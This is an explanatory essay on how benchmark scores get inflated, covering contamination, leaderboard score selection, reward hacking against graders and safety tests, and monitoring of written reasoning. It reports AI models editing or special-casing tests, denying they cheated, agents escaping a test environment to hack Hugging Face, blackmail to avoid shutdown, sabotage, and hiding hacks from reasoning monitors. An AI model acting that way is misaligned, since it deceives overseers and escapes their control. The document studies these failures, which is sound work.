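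### New problems for a maths benchmark

Language models add the risk of contamination, because they learn from web text, which often includes benchmark questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, re-tested GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

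To make the new problems as hard as the old ones, Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models released before GSM8K also each scored about the same on both sets.

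Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. With about 1,200 problems in each set, the two scores of a model that is right 70% of the time can easily differ by 3 points through chance, so a small drop in one model means little. But chance would not explain why almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also scored substantially lower.

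To test for memorisation, the researchers measured how likely each model was to generate the old test problems word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that contamination was part of the cause but leaves much of the variation between models unexplained.

The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Their developers may have been more careful to remove test questions from the training data, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that seeing the questions made little difference. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even models with inflated scores had real ability. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than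 half of the new problems.

*SHELF* (2026) also found that model rankings can carry over to new data, even when scores may not. It compared models that sort books by subject, using artificial catalogue records and two natural collections. In an early comparison, the ranking on the artificial records correlated with the rankings on the natural collections at 0.88 and 0.78.

### Training on the test task

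A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still prepare a model for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or choosing the data by its effect on benchmark scores. They do not regard this as malpractice, since nobody objects to teaching a model to answer questions, but it makes comparisons misleading if some models have had much more of this training than others.

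They examined 56 language models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To compare models that used different amounts of computing power, they fitted the equation

accuracy = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. They then gave every model the same additional training on similar questions and fitted the equation again.

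As a check, they gave this kind of training to copies of the older models only. If practice explained the newer models' lead, the trained copies should lead the originals by a similar margin.

| Comparison | Lead on MMLU, points | Lead on GSM8K, points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
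| The same, after further equal practice for all | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead almost disappeared after equal practice, and practice alone was enough to recreate it.

In another experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the effect of practice from that of contamination, using HellaSwag (a common-sense test) and a set of school science questions. Researchers normally score both by checking which answer is the most likely continuation according to the model, without showing it the options. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When the team listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as in MMLU, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests; memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the questions were the same both times.

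How much this matters depends on what people want to learn from the score. A model trained on maths problems is more useful to someone who wants maths problems solved. But the original 19-point lead does not show that newer training methods produce greater general ability from the same computing power.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives further evidence that training data resembling a benchmark can raise scores even when it doesn't contain the test questions. Its method selects training documents similar to benchmark questions. Removing overlaps with the test questions lowered the average score by only 0.2 points, and the method worked just as well when it matched documents to the benchmarks' practice questions instead of the test questions.

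It is hard to give models equal practice when a benchmark has no suitable training set. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, let models practise on the benchmark itself without showing them the answers, apart from one worked example. A model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with its most common one. To check that models were not just fitting the particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of a maths benchmark and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

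They applied this method to a maths model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and to versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. The further-trained versions led by an average of 27 points at first, but this lead nearly vanished after all the models had practised with the test format. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the outputs of a stronger model and kept its lead. Some training therefore seems to add ability that such practice cannot.

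Researchers can also make the format unfamiliar. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming problems. The best solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of five obscure languages, one of which uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. This is weak evidence that the Python scores were inflated, because the designers of these languages deliberately made them hard to write in. It does show that a perfect score in Python is a poor guide to how well a model programs in a language it has rarely seen.

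### Small models that memorised the answers

*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, 2025) showed how much deliberate cheating can raise benchmark scores. HELM-lite is a collection of ten benchmarks whose questions and answers are all available online. The researchers trained small models, none with more than 220 million parameters, on nine of the ten test sets and then ran them on all ten. The table compares one of them, a 69-million-parameter version of BART, with the best score on the public leaderboard in May 2025.

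| Benchmark | Best on the leaderboard | Small model | In its training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9% | 88.5% | yes |
| GSM8K | 95.6% | 98.0% | yes |
| MATH | 92.0% | 93.5% | yes |
| OpenBookQA | 97.2% | 0.0% | no |

The small model beat the leader on all nine benchmarks it had trained on but got nothing right on the tenth. Even a model with 23 million parameters beat the leader on eight of the nine.

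Hasan and colleagues built a worst case, so their experiment does not show how often developers cheat. The contaminated models in the GSM8K study lost a few points on new problems but remained useful, whereas Hasan and colleagues' models had learned only the answers. A single unseen test is enough to expose cheating this crude, but a developer who mixed test questions into a capable model's training data would be much harder to catch. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

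### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs. Each task gives the model a description of a problem in an open-source Python project and the code from before a programmer fixed it. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. Some of these tests must change from failing to passing, and others check that the fix has not broken anything else.

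In 2024 OpenAI had experienced programmers review the SWE-bench tasks, and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. It became a standard measure of coding ability, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one test imports a function named `get_annotation`, so it rejects any solution that uses another name. Other tests check for features that the description does not request.

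OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because models struggled with them, so the rate of flaws is probably lower in the whole benchmark than in this sample. But the audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. Above 84%, a higher score would indicate better guesses or better memory, which is an example of the extremal mechanism.

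The evidence of contamination is more direct. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, along with the release in which the developers had added it. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added to their scores.

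The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in the announcement, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. But OpenAI published examples that others can check, and one of its own models was among those that had memorised fixes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. According to the Center for AI Safety's page *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best models at first scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith, who are sceptical of benchmarks in general, warn that this gap does not measure contamination, because SWE-Bench Pro's designers made its tasks longer and harder.

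In eight months, the best score on the replacement's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited these tasks too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% are broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and an automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

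By either count, nearly a quarter of the tasks were broken in some other way, usually because the tests were too strict or the description was incomplete or misleading. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of these tasks. It may have memorised the original fix or predicted what the project's developers would do, and the score does not distinguish between the two. The rise from 23.3% still reflects a large improvement in coding, since most of the tasks were sound.

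### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena takes its questions from visitors rather than a fixed list. Visitors type in whatever they like, receive answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, so that a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of about 2 million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

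To see how much luck could contribute, they submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. But a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places without having a better model. With the same margin of error, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

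Private versions usually differ, so choosing the best involves more than luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of that difference may reflect a real preference among visitors for the second version. The paper's simulations also suggest a substantial benefit from private testing, but its figures are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

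Companies also learn from the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable parameters received 29.7% between them. In another case of training on the test task, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with different shares of this data. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test based on the site's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

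Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The site's operators rejected the charge of unfairness, arguing that a company isn't wronged just because another chooses to submit more models. This addresses part of the complaint about access, but even if every company could test 27 versions, publishing only the best would still inflate the scores. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

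### A proposal to cap perplexity

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a much simpler measure to slow the development of AI. It is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities that the model gives to the words or word fragments that actually come next in a text, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n, and perplexity = e^loss.

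A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal in which AI companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not go past a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

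Loss has advantages over an ordinary benchmark because it does not depend on a short list of questions with an answer key, and researchers can use it to forecast how capable a model will be after its initial training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers it to a limit on computing power because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware.

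Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that the measure is easy to game. A company can shift the number by changing how it sets up training or formats the evaluation. Loss also describes a model after its initial training, before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it improves by trial and reward. Kaplan gives examples of models with similar loss and very different scores on an index of capabilities:

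| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, but o1 and o3 score higher on the capability index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

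Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used open-weight models to estimate the size of this loophole. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose about 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because these models were built when nobody had a reason to avoid lowering perplexity.

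A cap reverses the usual incentive, since companies would want the measured loss to stay high while their models improved. They could do this without cheating by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan fears this would be a more dangerous way to develop AI. He would instead combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

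## Training AI models against a grader or a safety test

A benchmark usually scores a finished model, but in reinforcement learning the score is a training target from the start. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Developers use two main kinds of grader. A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, while a grader for programming tasks can run tests and reward the model if they pass. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models do the same job as the metrics researchers use to evaluate text, since both score a text. Researchers had already tried using such metrics as rewards, and when the metric counted the words a text shared with a reference version, models learned to write clumsy sentences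 that scored well. Yet research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics each take fewer than 10% of their citations from the other field, and Gehrmann argues that both keep encountering the same problems.

Training responds only to the score, so two attempts with equal scores get equal encouragement even if only one of them does the job. Suppose a model has to write the delivery-fee function, and the grader checks the fee for three orders: 60 from a non-member, 20 from a non-member and 20 from a member. This answer passes all three tests:

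```
def fee(total, member):
    if total == 20 and not member:
        return 5
    return 0
```

It also gives free delivery on a non-member's order of 30. The three tests even achieve full MC/DC on it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well with a grader without doing what the task's designers intended.

### True quality rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect of *Goodhart's law* on reward models. Tracking true quality with human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores. They used this model's preferences on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised language models against the smaller reward models, whose scores served as the proxy.

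The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, which generates n answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To compare different amounts of optimisation, the researchers used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would normally write. For best-of-n, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

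- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. Under best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls below its starting value when d exceeds α/β. The table uses invented constants (α = 1, β = 0.25) and assumes that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

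| Answers per question | d | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.66 |

The true score in this example peaks at about 150 answers, but anyone who saw only the proxy score would keep increasing the number of answers. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

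Ordinary measurement error would slow the rise in the true score but could not reverse it. The researchers attribute the reversal mainly to the extremal mechanism, because heavy optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

Larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons were more robust to optimisation, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't exploit the grader more. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, a common precaution, had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. The proxy score doesn't show when the true score peaks, so stopping at the right time requires some other way to detect the peak.

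The experiment probably understates the problem. Its "true" score came from a model, so the experiment leaves out the difference between what people approve of and what they want. The researchers also thought their GPT-3-series language models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Three years later, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that had found weaknesses in graders by themselves. They got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task setup. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them, so ignorance of what users wanted did not explain the behaviour. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that these examples come from particular tasks and do not show how common the behaviour is.

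Measuring how often models hack tests requires a reliable way to tell a hack from a solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. It takes coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. For the fee function, a "one-off" change would replace the assertion that the fee for an order of 20 is 5 with one that it is 6. A "conflicting" change would keep the correct assertion and add the wrong one beside it. The instructions give the specification priority over the tests, so a model that passes must have violated the specification.

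The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real projects. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered test that the original fix or the unchanged code could pass. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's models also wrote code that treated the test cases specially or interfered with how the tests compared results.

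These rates depend heavily on the conditions, as the conflicting tasks show:

| Change to the conditions | Models and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |

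The strict prompt told models to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. The loosest prompt told them to follow the specification and pass all the tests, so a model that cheated was still following one of its two instructions. The instruction to pass doesn't fully explain the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time under a prompt that never mentioned passing. The prompt made less difference on SWE-bench, where a looser one raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66%.

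Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered honest scores on the original benchmark. Making the tests read-only restored the honest scores and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still use the other cheating methods. Zhong and colleagues also used language models to detect the cheating. These models detected 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

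The rates come from tasks that can't be passed honestly, so they overstate how often the same models would cheat on sound tasks. But contradictory tests also occur outside experiments. OpenAI's audits of two well-known coding benchmarks found many tasks whose tests required something the description didn't mention. Training on tasks with such flaws would reward a model for guessing what the grader checks for.

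### What the 2026 figures add

Anthropic runs a similar test on its own models. *Reward Hacking*, which summarises Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with Claude Opus 4.6 on impossible tasks, with and without a prompt that discourages hacking.

| Tasks and prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no such prompt | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, prompt against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
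| Using a computer's graphical interface, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, prompt against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less under every condition. The older model hacked more on the interface tasks when the prompt discouraged hacking, so developers cannot assume that a warning that works in one setting will work in another.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Asking a model whether it cheated is therefore unreliable. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants a shortcut in each task that leaves a detectable trace, so no human or other model has to judge whether the tested model cheated, although this method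 detects only the planted shortcuts.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested models on unseen software problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, and some tried more and more specialised places when the obvious ones were empty. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that they learned the habit in training environments where the answer was available. But Gui tested only finished models, so the experiment cannot confirm where the habit came from.

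The most recent comparison is much more favourable to some developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the reward-hacking test in a public tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

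The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both hacked in 4.1% of tests and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. If the scenarios count equally, one scenario in which a model always cheats adds 4 points to its rate. The ranking among the models with the lowest rates therefore means little, but one or two scenarios could not explain the gap between them and the models above 50%.

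The 0.8% rate does not show that OpenAI has solved the problem. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Gui counted attempts on problems near the limit of what the models could do, whereas Gray Swan used a fixed set of scenarios and a broader definition of hacking. A developer can also lower its rate either by making a model less inclined to cheat in general or by training it on scenarios that resemble the test, and readers cannot tell which from the rate alone.

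### Bad habits can spread

People worry about reward hacking in tests partly because it may predict worse behaviour elsewhere. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) expresses this concern about settings "where the stakes are higher". Two training experiments support this concern.

In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples of hacking that did only minor harm. The rate of successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were all synthetic and similar in structure, which makes it easier for hacking to carry over from one task to another.

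Hubinger (2025) describes a more realistic version at Anthropic. The researchers gave a model information about ways to hack and then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. It learned to hack, as they expected. Without being trained to, it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the research project itself. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts then produced good behaviour on chat-like tests, but those results don't show that the model would behave well in other settings.

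### Two ways to get a good safety score

A safety test is a benchmark for behaviour, so training can distort it in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compares training on cases like the test with training on something else. The work followed a finding from the previous year that some AI models took extreme actions in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

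Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. It misbehaved 22% of the time, on average, in three such dilemmas, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4's initial training predated the dilemmas' publication, so it could not have learned them from the web.

The researchers first trained the model against the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted temptation. Although every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test, the misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. These responses showed the same behaviour but included reasons for it, and training on them reduced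 the rate to about 3%.

The alternative was to train on conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks the AI for advice. The conversations involved no tools. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

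| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right behaviour with reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models are equally safe by this test, but they differed on a separate automated assessment that covers a much wider range of behaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, and the model trained on advice did best overall. The advice data also worked with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Most of its benefit came from the final rewriting. Without that step, the rate in the three dilemmas was 19%, only slightly better than with no added training.

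Anthropic's released models suggest the same thing. The company trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training. Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, so the test can no longer distinguish a model trained on similar dilemmas from later models that were not.

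The controlled experiment is better evidence than the released models, which differ in many other ways because Anthropic improved several parts of its safety training at once. However, Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and describe the advice conversations as the best they developed outside the test's own format. Choosing a dataset by its score inflates that score, as with the best of twenty test suites. Luck on the three dilemmas would not explain why the same model also did better on the wider assessment, but that assessment is Anthropic's own, and it too will become less useful if the company starts choosing training data to raise scores on it.

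Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training against the test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They still consider it sensible for a narrow fault, such as one trick that gets a model to ignore its rules. In that case the test covers nearly everything the developers want to fix, whereas the blackmail test was meant to sample a much broader problem.

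### Why broader training carried over

Other training data also worked. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had completed only its initial training on text and trained it further on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave well. The documents looked like ordinary web text and did not demonstrate how to respond to the test. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Stories alone also helped, even though they did not focus on blackmail or the kinds of temptation in the test. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

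A third method required even less new material. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had used conversations without tools, whereas the dilemmas gave the model tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to the existing conversations and varied the background instructions. Misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use in answering the users' requests.

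These results fit the researchers' explanation of the original failure. They think the safety training left a gap, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from the web about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. As one piece of evidence, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage dilemma when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They also considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, but behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, even in models that had received none of the new data. If the first explanation is right, practising refusals in one kind of scenario fills only a small part of the gap, and teaching the model more fully how Claude should behave fills more of it.

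None of the broader methods guarantees good behaviour outside the assessments, and a blackmail rate of 19% is still high. It is also hard to predict which traits will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that the debate about why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common rests mostly on qualitative arguments. It proposes a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures responsible and reports tests on several training set-ups. Measuring those pressures would give developers evidence about a trait beyond the model's final score on a safety test.

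### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from 2025, found that monitoring this reasoning can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model. OpenAI also found that penalising a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed cheating could produce more capable and better-behaved agents, as long as the optimisation was light.

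Google measured how such training can go wrong by analysing an existing run in which the training process put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes the analysis in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. A developer who tracked only those terms would have thought the model was hacking much less, but features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

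For a rough calculation from these figures, suppose the model initially hacked 100 times and that a 26% rise in suspicious features means 26% more hacks.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, the number of hacks the model disclosed in its reasoning fell by only about 10%, while the number it concealed roughly quadrupled. Most of the 61% drop must then come from a change in what the model wrote, because the hacking did not decline.

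A model's vocabulary might have changed during training anyway, so Google compared the run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, since models can learn more shortcuts during reinforcement learning even without such pressure.

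In Anthropic's experiment, training against the test fixed the behaviour the test sampled but left other behaviour largely unchanged. In Google's run, the training pressure reduced the evidence of hacking but did not stop the hacking. Google could detect this only because it also examined the solutions.

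## Keeping test generation separate from the reported measure

Software testers have a long-standing rule for keeping coverage informative, which is not to use it to produce the tests. In full, the advice has three steps:

1. Derive the tests from the requirements, or from another source that does not depend on the code.
2. Run the tests, and only then measure coverage.
3. Treat each gap as a question about the requirements, the tests or the code, and base any new test on the answer.

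Automation makes it tempting to skip the question in the third step. A tool may need only seconds to find an input that runs an unexecuted line, but the input doesn't explain why the existing tests never ran that line.

### From aviation standards to everyday programming

The advice is about as old as MC/DC. According to Gay and colleagues, Chilenski and Miller recommended in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (1994) that coverage be used to supplement test generation, not as its target.

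The aviation standard DO-178B, published in 1992, required MC/DC for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Its predecessor, DO-178A, had called for structural testing, which means writing tests from the source code, but DO-178B dropped the term. In a NASA tutorial, Hayhurst, Chilenski and others (2001) quote an official clarification of the reasons. Tests written from the code cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, and they may miss simple coding errors. People who start from the code also tend to accept whatever it outputs as the expected result.

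Under DO-178B, engineers first check that their tests cover every requirement, then measure how much of the code those same tests exercise, because requirements-based tests can miss code that no requirement calls for. Hayhurst sums up the principle by calling coverage "a measure, not a method". The current standard, DO-178C, keeps this arrangement. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes the goal of coverage analysis as showing that the requirements-based tests are adequate, or finding out how to refine them.

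The consultant Brian Marick reached similar conclusions about programming outside aviation, where most programmers have no certification authority to satisfy. *A Manager's Guide to Evaluating Test Suites* (Marick, Bach and Kaner, 2000) calls coverage a useful but usually minor part of judging a suite. Marick and his colleagues would first look for code with little or no coverage, then sample the missed branches in the most important code and ask why each one was missed. The tester may have run out of time, made a mistake in one test, or neglected a whole category such as error handling.

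In a passage quoted in CodeAhoy's *The Problem With Code Coverage Metrics* (2016), Marick also described organisations that required 85% coverage before release. A few people had gone substantially higher, and everyone else was "clustered right around 85%". He doubted that they had all run out of worthwhile tests at the same point. This is a consultant's observation, not a study, but it fits what Goodhart's law predicts.

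Fowler (2012), in *Test Coverage*, expects thoughtful testing to produce coverage in the upper 80s or 90s and would be suspicious of 100%. Aviation rules require complete coverage or an explanation for every exception. The difference is mostly about oversight, since certification authorities can ask how a team closed each gap, while a manager who sees only the percentage can't tell how the gaps were closed. Fowler therefore thinks coverage is useful to the people writing the tests but of little value to management.

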